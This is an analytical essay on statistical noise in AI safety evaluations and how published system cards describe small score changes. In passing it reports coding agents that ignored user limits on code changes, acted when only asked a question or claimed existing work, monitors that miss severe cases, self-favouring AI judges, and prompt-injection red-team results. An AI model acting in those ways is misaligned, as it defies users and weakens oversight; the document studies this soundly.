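Wang found that a simple model predicts these sizes quite well. It assumes that most questions are either easy or hard for the model being tested, with fewer in between, and describes this spread with a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the average score p. Half of the total variance p(1 − p) then comes from differences between questions and half from variation between responses to the same question, so the variance of the difference between two runs is p(1 − p) per question. For a score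 of 90% on 500 prompts, the standard error of that difference is √(0.09 ÷ 500) = 1.3 points. A two-point movement would therefore be common even if the tested model had not changed.

For comparisons between different models, Wang measured both parts on several public tests:

- On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per model to each, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half of the one due to responses.
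- On SWE-bench Verified, 500 software-repair tasks, Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training). The question part was about one-sixth of the response part.
- On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, question variation dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and response variation at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

Averaging several responses per prompt shrinks only the response part of the variation, so how much it helps depends on how large the prompt part is relative to the response part. If the prompt part's standard deviation is half the response part's, averaging four responses per prompt reduces the standard error of a delta to √(0.5² + 1 ÷ 4) ÷ √(0.5² + 1) = 63% of its size with one response per prompt.

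| Responses per prompt | Question part equal to response part | One-half | One-sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 79% | 63% | 52% |
| 16 | 73% | 50% | 30% |
| 36 | 72% | 47% | 23% |
| No limit | 71% | 45% | 16% |

In the SWE-bench comparison, the two runs differed by 1.7 standard errors with one response per task, which was inconclusive. Averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints raised this to 3.5 standard errors, a clear difference.

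Wang warns that the average can be the wrong thing to measure in ability tests, because a model that is right 60% of the time could reach 100% by taking a majority vote of its own answers. This is less of a problem for behaviour tests, because a user normally sees only one response.

An evaluator can estimate response variation more precisely from the results on each question than from the spread of a few overall averages. In Wang's example of 100 questions and five runs, the per-question estimate had a variance about 500 times smaller. With few runs, some response variation also remains in the estimate of variation between questions, and the evaluator has to subtract it. Without that correction, Wang's estimates of variation between questions on MATH500 were off by about 70% with five answers per question.

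The analysis ignored clusters, and all the tests measured correctness, so response variation on a refusal test could be much smaller.

### Variation between checkpoints

A model's scores still change near the end of training, when little else should be changing. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, evaluated the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a science test, varied over a range of 1.7 points. If the scores were independent and roughly normal, that range among 30 values would imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 ÷ 4.1 = 0.4 points, and two checkpoints would typically differ by 0.4 × √2 = 0.6 points.

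Heineman and colleagues define a test's noise as the standard deviation of its scores over the final checkpoints, divided by the average score. Its signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar computing power, again divided by the average. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise.

Developers often train small models on two collections of text, then train a large model on the collection that gave the better small model. To see whether a test's signal-to-noise ratio matters for these decisions, the researchers used models trained on 25 collections. They counted how often the small models (60 million to 750 million parameters) ranked a pair of collections in the same order as models with a billion parameters. Tests with a higher signal-to-noise ratio gave the same order more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Signal alone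 and noise alone were both poor predictors of how often the orders matched.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints raised the share of correct decisions on the 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Dropping noisy questions helped too. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios gave 2.6 points more correct decisions than using all of them, so a larger test isn't always better. The biggest gains came from replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised the share of correct decisions from 51% to 90%. Graded harm scores might have a similar advantage over pass-or-fail verdicts, but the study covered only knowledge, mathematics and code.

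Some tests, such as the yes-or-no test BoolQ, have little sampling variation but a lot of variation between checkpoints. On these tests, the usual standard error makes a comparison between two training methods look much more certain than it is. But neither checkpoint variation nor the spread of repeated runs includes the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

### Why two training runs cannot show what caused a delta

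Suppose a developer trains one model with an old method and one with a new method, and the new model refuses harmful requests 2 percentage points more often. With enough prompts, the interval around that difference can be very narrow, but it describes only these two models. Another run of the old method with a different random seed (the number that sets the starting weights or the order of the data) might also have scored 2 points higher. With only one run of each method, the developer can't estimate how much runs of the same method differ.

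If the standard deviation between runs were 1 point, two runs of the same method would differ by more than 2 points about 16% of the time, since 2 ÷ (1 × √2) = 1.41 standard errors. To detect a true 2-point effect 80% of the time, the developer would need 7.85 × (1² + 1²) ÷ 2² = 3.9, or about four runs of each method. In practice, the developer would need five or six, because they would have to estimate the standard deviation from so few runs. Detecting a 1-point effect would take at least 16 runs of each method, or 32 in total instead of 2.

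Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, to measure how much scores vary between training runs. They consider such experiments too expensive for large models. However, tests whose scores varied more with starting weights or data order also varied more between checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), and measuring checkpoint variation requires no extra training. A developer could also repeat only the last stage of training, although this would miss variation from the earlier stages.

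The size of the effect varies by test. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in training seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than sampling noise would explain, while on HellaSwag fewer did.

Most of the evidence comes from small models and ability tests, so it doesn't show how far refusal or honesty scores would move if a developer retrained a leading model. A new release also usually combines many changes, so even with many runs we could attribute a difference in scores only to the combined changes.

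### Hosted models vary at "deterministic" settings

A model often gives different responses to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where they should be identical. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a hosted model, the order can depend on the chip and on how many other requests the server is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then differs too.

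*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts across several chips and batch sizes. They were negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by a few points across repeated runs at fixed settings. Reasoning models varied most, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought.

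Much of this variation affects only the wording. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of repeated runs of GPT-4o mini at temperature zero produced distinct outputs, compared with 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. In *The Instability of Safety*, which tested 876 harmful prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text in all five temperature-zero runs for 17.6% of prompts, but the verdict changed on only 9.2%.

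The average score can also stay fairly stable when many verdicts change between runs. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3.1 8B's verdict changed at least once in five runs on 23.6% of prompts, or about 207 of the 876. If the test has only two verdicts and each of these prompts has an independent 50% chance of a refusal, the number of refusals has a standard deviation of √(207 × 0.25) = 7.2, or 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two complete runs is √2 times as large, or about 1.2 points. A single response is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles a borderline prompt, even when the overall score is fairly stable.

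Some hosted models don't let users control the temperature. DeepSeek's documentation says that its reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) checked this by sending the same problem twice with the temperature at zero, and got the same correct answer with two different derivations. GPT-5 doesn't accept the setting, but its success rate was close to 96% in each of three runs in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

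Temperature can change average behaviour as well as its spread. In *The Instability of Safety*, models complied with harmful requests least often at the highest temperature, perhaps because their responses were less coherent. Seryakov asked Llama 3.1 8B to play a poker hand against opponents with different first names, 400 times per name. At a temperature of 0.7 the model was more aggressive towards some names than others, but at 1.0 it was more aggressive towards different names. With ten names at each temperature, some of this change could be chance. The result is still a good reason to test both models, and run the A/A test, at the settings users will have.

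### Grader variation

An evaluator can measure a grader's random errors by having it score the same responses again. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test with images, did this three times, and the scores barely changed. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times. The resulting intervals were narrow but still about as wide as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

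A grader's consistency can also depend on which model it is grading. In *The Instability of Safety*, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave conflicting verdicts on identical text for 1 of 643 Llama prompts (0.2%) but for 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts (5.8%).

Replacing the grader usually changes scores far more. Two graders in the same study, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 responses and agreed on 89.1% of them. Llama counted 30,453 as refusals (87.0%) and Haiku counted 28,136 (80.4%), so switching from Llama to Haiku would lower the refusal rate by 6.6 points. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that six graders agreed more closely on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where one grader called most responses unsafe.

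Even a new version of the same grader can shift scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese-language school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The average marks of the harshest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart, although all 12 agreed about equally well with human markers on which essays were better. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined moved the marks, by up to 133 points. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. An evaluator could likewise regrade a fixed set of old responses whenever the grader changes.

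Asking the same grader to vote several times does little to correct its errors if it tends to repeat them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), graders picked the better of two responses. One small grader, Qwen3-1.7B, made such similar errors on repeated attempts that five votes raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. With a correlation of 0.95 between errors, typical of the Qwen graders tested, five votes count as about 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.95) = 1.04 independent ones.

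Kaplan points out that even when a grader's bias is the same for both models and cancels out of the difference between their scores, the grader can still miss a change in behaviour of a kind it can't recognise.

### More samples do not remove bias

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a natural A/A check. To estimate how GPT-5.5 would behave in real use, OpenAI took past conversations between users and an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, with identifying details removed. It had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each, and an automated system labelled the results. OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 Thinking write new responses to the same kind of conversations. The rates of bad behaviour in these responses differed from those in its original responses by more than chance would explain, even though the model was the same.

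OpenAI attributes the mismatch to bias in the method and says its estimates sometimes contain "significant biases". It says such estimates are imperfect because traffic and the labelling system change over time, and because it is hard to reconstruct the context in which a model originally responded. It adds that in earlier research the method could still predict whether true rates would rise very significantly.

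Random variation and bias combine as follows:

(Typical error)² = (standard error)² + bias²

Suppose a method overstates a rate by 2 points and has a standard error of 2 points with 500 prompts. Its typical error is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.6 points, but the typical error would still be √(0.6² + 2²) = 2.1 points, and adding more prompts could not bring it below 2.

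To measure the difference between the models, evaluators should therefore compare GPT-5.5's new responses with GPT-5.4 Thinking's new responses rather than its original ones. This removes any bias that affects both models equally, but some biases may not. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details makes some accurate responses look like fabrications, and that this may affect the two models differently. GPT-5.5 also had to continue conversations that the older model began, which could affect its behaviour in ways that an A/A test of GPT-5.4 Thinking wouldn't reveal.

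### What an A/A test can and cannot show

An A/A test reveals only the variation that the evaluator allows to vary:

| What the evaluator repeats | Variation that can appear in the delta |
|---|---|
| Grading of the same responses | Random errors by the grader |
| Responses to the same prompts | The above, plus randomness in responses and hosting |
| The whole test with new prompts | The above, plus the choice of prompts |
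| Training, then the whole test with new prompts | The above, plus differences between training runs |

The choice affects which mistakes an evaluator can detect. Rerunning the 61 prompts of Anthropic's Claude Code test, for example, would not expose the mistake of treating its 610 runs as independent, because each prompt is equally difficult both times and its difficulty cancels in the comparison. Repeatedly dividing the prompts at random into two groups and comparing the model's scores on them would expose it, because the gaps between the groups would be larger than the formula for independent runs predicts.

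A small difference in an A/A test doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a grader that wrongly fails 10% of good responses does so in both runs. It also doesn't show that the evaluation can detect a real change, because an evaluation that every model passes would produce no difference between runs.

For this reason, Kaplan also tested models with known changes, which he introduced by training them on medical advice that included a chosen share of subtly harmful advice. Llama 3.1 8B behaved worse as the harmful share rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, behaved no differently from a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. An evaluator who tested it only with reasoning on could have had a flawless A/A result and still missed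 the change.

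## How published system cards describe small deltas

When a company releases a model, outsiders get a table of scores and a phrase such as "on par", and have to judge whether the scores support it. They seldom get an A/A test or a paired interval. OpenAI's cards refer to statistical significance but often omit the figures a reader would need to check it. Google's safety tables give only the change from an earlier model, while Anthropic prints a margin of error beside many of its scores.

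### OpenAI calls GPT-5.5 "on par"

In April 2026 OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. The score is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. The company picked cases that its existing models handled badly, so failures are much more common in this test than in ordinary use.

| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change from GPT-5.4 (points) |
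|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.979 | +0.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.993 | −0.7 |
| Harassment | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 | +3.2 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | −7.5 |
| Hate | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 | −7.5 |
| Self-harm | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 | −2.8 |
| Violence | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 | +1.5 |
| Sexual | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.8 |
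| Sexual content involving minors | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.941 | −2.5 |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.5 "performs on par with GPT-5.4-Thinking" and that the regressions in most categories are not statistically significant. It doesn't name the exceptions, and the table has no sample sizes or intervals.

Six of the nine categories fell, which is unremarkable (sign test, p = 2 × (1 + 9 + 36 + 84) ÷ 512 = 0.51). But the falls average 3.6 points and the rises average 1.8.

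The fall on extremism could be trivial or serious, depending on how many prompts OpenAI used. If each prompt counts once as a pass or a fail, a score of 0.925 requires at least 40 prompts, with three failures. GPT-5.4 passed everything, so all three changes are for the worse, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 40 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5%, GPT-5.5's observed rate. With 80 prompts, there would be six failures and p = 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03. With several hundred, there would be little doubt that the model had got worse on these prompts.

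OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported statistically significant improvements over GPT-5.2 on nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm. In the table above, those gains are 0.7 and 2.6 points, and GPT-5.5 then lost 0.7 and 2.8. Losses of about the same size on the same test should also be significant, so these two categories may be among the unnamed exceptions, unless OpenAI changed the test or updated GPT-5.4 between the two cards. GPT-5.5 may really have lost what GPT-5.4 gained, or GPT-5.4 may have scored well partly by chance, since significant results tend to exaggerate the true change.

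"On par" is a claim of equivalence, which needs a margin, and OpenAI doesn't state one. The score on sexual content involving minors fell 2.5 points, from 0.966 to 0.941. In an unpaired comparison, V = 0.966 × 0.034 + 0.941 × 0.059 = 0.0884, so a fall of this size becomes significant at about 1.96² × 0.0884 ÷ 0.025² = 540 prompts per model. With 200 prompts, "not significant" would mean only that the test was too small to detect a change most people would care about.

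OpenAI investigated the low hate score and explained in a footnote that it came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and that its policies permit such translations. This is a good reason not to call the result a safety regression, but it doesn't show that behaviour stayed the same, because GPT-5.4 presumably received the same requests and scored 0.943. GPT-5.5 may be more willing to translate hateful text, which would be a real but permitted change. OpenAI could have settled this by regrading both models' responses under the corrected rule, but the table still shows the original scores. The footnote covers only the hate category, although the extremism score fell by the same amount. Staff who look for grading errors only where a score has dropped will miss errors that made the new model look better.

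### Scores that move from one card to the next

OpenAI warns that scores for older models may differ from those published at launch. These differences can be much larger than the small deltas between models. On HealthBench, which tests the quality and safety of a model's answers about health, GPT-5.2 scored 63.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% in the GPT-5.4 card, a gap of 0.7 points. In the GPT-5.5 card, the same two models scored 60.7% and 55.7% before any adjustment for length, a gap of 5.0 points. GPT-5.4's average answer also shrank from 3,311 characters to 2,275 between the two cards. OpenAI says it updated its version of HealthBench and recomputed the scores, but a reader can't tell how much of the shift came from the test and how much from changes to the models or their settings.

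Estimates from real traffic can be misread in a similar way. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, so 0.0466% would not. For GPT-5.5, it estimated that about 0.056% would not. The second figure is 20% higher (0.056 ÷ 0.0466 = 1.20), but the first comes from conversations people had with GPT-5.2 and the second from conversations they had with GPT-5.4, and users may have asked for different things. Given the biases OpenAI found in this method, four decimal places also imply far more precision than the estimates have.

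System cards report some changes only as ratios. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found GPT-5.5's individual claims "23% more likely to be factually correct". Taken literally, that is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct (1 ÷ 1.23). OpenAI may have meant that errors fell by 23%, which would be a much smaller change in the share of correct claims. GPT-5.5's responses contained an error only 3% less often, which OpenAI attributes to the model making more claims per response. A user who reads one answer at a time would therefore notice less improvement than the 23% figure suggests.

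### Replaying coding sessions

OpenAI made a more informative comparison using recordings of its own staff working with coding agents. It cut each session off partway through and had both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue from the same point. A simulator supplied the results of any tools the models tried to use, so they could not affect real systems. To check the simulator, OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to tell original sessions from simulated ones, and it picked the original 52.5% of the time, close to guessing. A monitoring model then graded each continuation for misaligned behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4.

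OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.5 is "slightly more misaligned" than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, almost entirely at low severity. The rate at severity 3 was 0.01% for both models, and no continuation reached severity 4. When staff grouped the flagged cases by the user's situation and the model's behaviour, some groups showed statistically significant increases. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits the user set on code changes, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question.

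This is much more informative to a developer than "on par" because it gives a direction and a severity, and names behaviours that engineers can try to fix. Starting both models from the same point also makes a paired analysis possible. The evidence for particular behaviours is weaker, because OpenAI formed the groups after seeing the flagged cases, and with many groups some will show an increase by chance. A fresh set of sessions would show whether those increases persist.

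Equal rates of severe behaviour are also weak evidence that the models' true rates are the same, because the observed rate was only 0.01%. If OpenAI had replayed 20,000 sessions, each model would have had about two severe cases, and a doubling would easily have gone unnoticed. The monitor could also miss cases. It recognised 97.6% of known severity-3 cases, but that figure comes from classifying 21 transcripts ten times each. On 63 borderline cases, it assigned severity 3 or above only 69% of the time.

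### GPT-6 Astra and partial use of intervals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of tests, which uses a fixed collection of jailbreak prompts. Attacking models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which OpenAI notes is why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, score lower. The intervals show how precisely OpenAI measured each refusal rate on prompts of this kind, but they can't correct for prompts chosen to defeat the older models. Testing Astra on attacks it had trained against would introduce a different bias, which OpenAI partly addressed by taking half of the prompts from an attacker not used in training.

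OpenAI says that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations, and that a regression on hateful images is not statistically significant. This wording resembles that of the GPT-5.5 card. To support the first claim, Astra would have to pass a non-inferiority test on every evaluation, each with its own margin.

OpenAI also corrected this card after publication. On 22 September it revised Astra's HealthBench results because the original runs were misconfigured, and noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests. Anyone comparing Astra with a later model should therefore record which version of the card they used.

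### Google prints the change without the scores

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) includes a safety table that compares the model with Gemini 3.0 Pro. The table lists changes of +0.10% for text safety, +0.11% for multilingual safety and −0.33% for responses to images. Improvements are marked in green and regressions in red.

The plus and minus signs are easy to misread. Google introduces the figures as an "increase or decrease in performance", which would make +0.10% an improvement. In a footnote, Google explains that positive numbers are improvements for tone, but it doesn't cover the safety rows. In those rows, Google labels only positive numbers "non-egregious", and it uses similar words for losses that its staff had reviewed, so a plus sign must mean more policy violations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* avoids this ambiguity by printing "Lower is better" beside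 the text-safety figure.

Read this way, Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse on two of the three safety measures. Google nevertheless wrote that it "outperforms Gemini 3.0 Pro across both safety and tone". The same claim appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, beside very different numbers:

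| Comparison | Text safety | Multilingual safety | Image safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 |

Google wrote that Gemini 3.7 Flash "performs similarly" to its predecessor, although the text-safety figure was +1.17 points, a larger change than any in the Gemini 3.1 Pro comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* uses the same phrase but adds that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly". "Performs similarly" is a weaker claim than "outperforms", but it also needs a margin. The sizes of the changes don't explain the choice of words, so readers are better off ignoring the summary and looking at the signs of the changes.

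None of the complete tables includes an interval or the number of prompts. Even if every changed verdict went in the same direction, making V 0.001, detecting a change of 0.10 points 80% of the time would take 7.85 × 0.001 ÷ 0.001² = 7,850 prompts. If 1% of verdicts changed, some for the better and some for the worse, it would take 78,500. Google may have tests that large, but a reader who doesn't know should treat Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures as showing no detected change in either direction.

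The tables also leave out the starting level. An increase of 0.10 percentage points would hardly matter if 10% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's responses broke the rules, but it would double the violation rate if only 0.1% did. Readers can't work out the level by adding up changes from successive cards, because Google revises its tests and says the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

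Google says it expects some variation in its automated results, so it reviews flagged responses by hand. The reviewers found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" false positives or not egregious. This matters because a small rise in borderline answers is less serious than one new answer that helps somebody hurt a child. But Google doesn't say how many responses the reviewers read or how many exceptions they found. If many of the new model's violations were false positives, many of the old model's probably were too, and removing them only from the new model's results would bias the comparison in its favour.

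### Anthropic's margins

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* already had margins in 2025, and the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has many more. They appear to be 95% half-widths, since that reading reproduces the ± 0.66% beside the election score of one failure in 300. If we also treat the two models' scores as independent, we can calculate the margin on the difference, as was done earlier for child safety. The table compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5, both through the API without a system prompt. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.)

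| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 | Difference in points | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn harmful requests | 97.09% ± 0.20 | 94.67% ± 0.73 | −2.4 ± 0.8 | "somewhat below" recent models |
| Single-turn requests on disordered eating | 97.88% ± 0.66 | 95.69% ± 0.96 | −2.2 ± 1.2 | "performed comparably" |
| Multi-turn child safety | 89% ± 5 | 84% ± 6 | −5 ± 8 | "within the margin of error" |
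| Multi-turn suicide and self-harm | 54% ± 14 | 60% ± 14 | +6 ± 20 | "comparable overall performance" |

Anthropic reports a decline for single-turn harmful requests, and the fall of 2.4 points is statistically significant. The margins of error may be too narrow, because the test covers seven languages and translations of the same prompt would form a cluster of related results. Even if all seven translations always gave the same result, the margin would grow by a factor of √7, to ± 2.0 points, and the fall would still be significant.

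The disordered-eating score fell almost as far, and by these margins that fall is significant too, so Anthropic's description of the two models as performing "comparably" is wrong. Correcting for clustering could widen the margins. On the mathematics test that Miller examined, which had ten translations of each problem, this correction made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The same factor here would give a margin of ± 2.2, as large as the fall itself. The result would then be undetermined, which still wouldn't show that the models are comparable.

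Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's margins don't allow for clusters. In the Claude 4.1 card, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses 98.45% (± 0.46%) of the time with standard thinking and 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking, or 98.76% (± 0.29%) combined. The combined margin matches the one for averaging two independent results, √(0.46² + 0.36²) ÷ 2 = 0.29. But Anthropic presumably sent the same prompts in both settings, which would correlate the results and widen the true margin to as much as (0.46 + 0.36) ÷ 2 = 0.41.

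The September margins also differ widely between models. On single-turn harmful requests, Fable 5.1's ± 0.73 corresponds to about 3,600 independent responses (1.96² × 0.9467 × 0.0533 ÷ 0.0073²), and Claude Opus 5's ± 0.16 corresponds to about 53,000. Either Anthropic ran far fewer responses for Fable 5.1 or it calculated the margins differently.

"Within the margin of error" is accurate for child safety, since −5 ± 8 includes zero. The interval runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 3, so the result does not establish whether the score changed. The standard error is 7.8 ÷ 1.96 = 4.0 points, which gives a minimum detectable difference of 2.80 × 4.0 = 11 points.

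The suicide and self-harm test is too small to support calling the two models "comparable". A margin of 14 points at 60% corresponds to about 50 conversations, and the minimum detectable difference between the models is 28 points (2.80 × 19.8 ÷ 1.96). Anthropic was right not to present the rise from 54% to 60% as an improvement, but the test also couldn't have ruled out a fall of 10 points.

### When Anthropic says "noise" and when it says "improved"

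Anthropic puts the best score in each column in bold and underlines the second best, and notes in some captions that this ignores the margin of error. In the self-harm table, Opus 5 has the highest multi-turn score at 69% (± 9%) and Mythos 5 the lowest at 54% (± 14%). The difference is 15 ± 17 points, so even the best and worst of the five models are not significantly different, although the bold type encourages readers to see a winner.

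Equal scores don't rule out a real difference. In a test of harmful tasks on a computer, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 each refused 96 of 112 tasks (85.71%). Anthropic calls their rates comparable, but if the scores are treated as independent, the difference of zero has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(2 × 0.8571 × 0.1429 ÷ 112) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points. A paired analysis might narrow this margin considerably if both models refused mostly the same tasks.

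Anthropic gives a clearer explanation for a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts against each model in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 per model. It succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, a difference Anthropic calls "not distinguishable from noise". If each of the seven successes were equally likely to fall on either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time. All five successes against Opus 5 also came from a single scenario, which further weakens the evidence for a real difference.

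The same table shows 70 successful attacks on the older Fable 5, and Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 more robust. That is probably right, but the 70 successes came from only six scenarios, so they are not independent of each other. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two scenarios. If those two were among the six, only four scenarios changed outcome, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. Counting scenarios ignores how often each attack worked, so it probably understates the evidence, while counting attempts overstates it.

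The word "improved" is well supported for political even-handedness, even though no margin of error was published. A grader compared the model's answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts taking opposite political positions, and the score rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3% for Mythos 5.1. If each pair is an independent pass or fail, the difference is +3.4 ± 1.4 points. The pairs cover nine kinds of task on each of 150 topics, so the margin could be three times as wide (± 4.1) if all nine results on a topic always moved together. They evidently don't, because Anthropic traces the improvement to two of the nine tasks, writing humorous political stories and arguing for a position. For the same reason, the higher score isn't good evidence that the model became more even-handed in other kinds of political request.

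### The behavioural audit

Anthropic also runs an automated audit that looks for a wide range of bad behaviour. An investigator model, either Mythos 5 or a version of it with reduced safety training, tests the target model in simulated situations. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, make up tool results and restart the conversation. Mythos 5 then scores each session on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user or bypassing a requirement for human approval. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each target model, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions.

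Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 "a slight regression" from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and an improvement over Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The charts show 95% confidence intervals, so readers can roughly compare each gap with its error. Their vertical axes often stop well below the maximum score of 10, which makes small gaps look large.

The judge scores every session on nearly every dimension, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic explains that this makes absolute scores hard to interpret and useful mainly for comparing models. Averaging over so many irrelevant sessions also shrinks the differences. If a behaviour could arise in only 2% of sessions, a rise of 2 points in those sessions would raise the average by 0.04. "Slight" can therefore describe a large change in a few situations or a tiny one everywhere, and the reader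 needs examples to tell which.

The number of sessions also overstates the amount of independent evidence. In the conversation scenarios, two investigators work from the same description, so their sessions form a cluster. If the two scores always matched, intervals that ignored the clustering would be too narrow by a factor of about √(4,100 ÷ 2,100) = 1.4.

Anthropic defines about 60 dimensions. If two models behaved identically, about 60 × 0.05 = 3 dimensions would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. Anthropic mentions no correction for this in its account of the audit. Some of its wording is also ambiguous. For example, it writes that Mythos 5.1 has a "significantly lower" tendency to ignore explicit constraints, which could mean statistically significant or simply much lower.

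Anthropic tested whether Claude models favour Claude when acting as judges. It had several models grade the same transcripts of bad behaviour, labelled as written either by Claude or by another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, by about 0.1 points out of 10. Anthropic calls this a "clear" bias of low magnitude, reporting both its direction and its size. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show the bias clearly, which is mildly reassuring about Mythos 5, the audit's judge. The test wouldn't detect a judge that favours a familiar style regardless of the label.

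Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal discussions. The review found the draft accurate but noted that it omitted a borderline result on a sensitive kind of content. Anthropic replied that it left out the result for being within noise. That is a poor rule for safety findings, since a borderline result may be the first sign of a real decline. Anthropic also doesn't apply the rule consistently. It reported that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on factual accuracy, although the difference was within the error bars.

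### What critics object to and what the developers can answer

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, argues that many of the tests have become too easy to be informative. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he complains that Anthropic's models have outgrown its formal tests, leaving the company to proceed "on the basis of vibes". He also objects that evaluation is increasingly automated, with Claude evaluating Claude.

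Anthropic's September card partly addresses the complaint about easy tests. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training ran simulated social-media influence campaigns and scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. These scores fall in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. But they are close to the maximum, and the targets were simulated people, so Anthropic classifies the result as "inconclusive" and says it is developing a better test. That label is right, but it leaves open what the company should do in the meantime.

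Anthropic supplements automated evaluation with policy experts who read transcripts in each risk area. They noticed changes that the self-harm score was far too imprecise to reveal. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to suggest substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, which have not been shown to help much. It was more likely to ask directly about suicidal thoughts. But it sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, and Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt before launch to discourage this. Such changes can cancel out and leave the pass rate the same, so reading transcripts is valuable whatever the statistics show.

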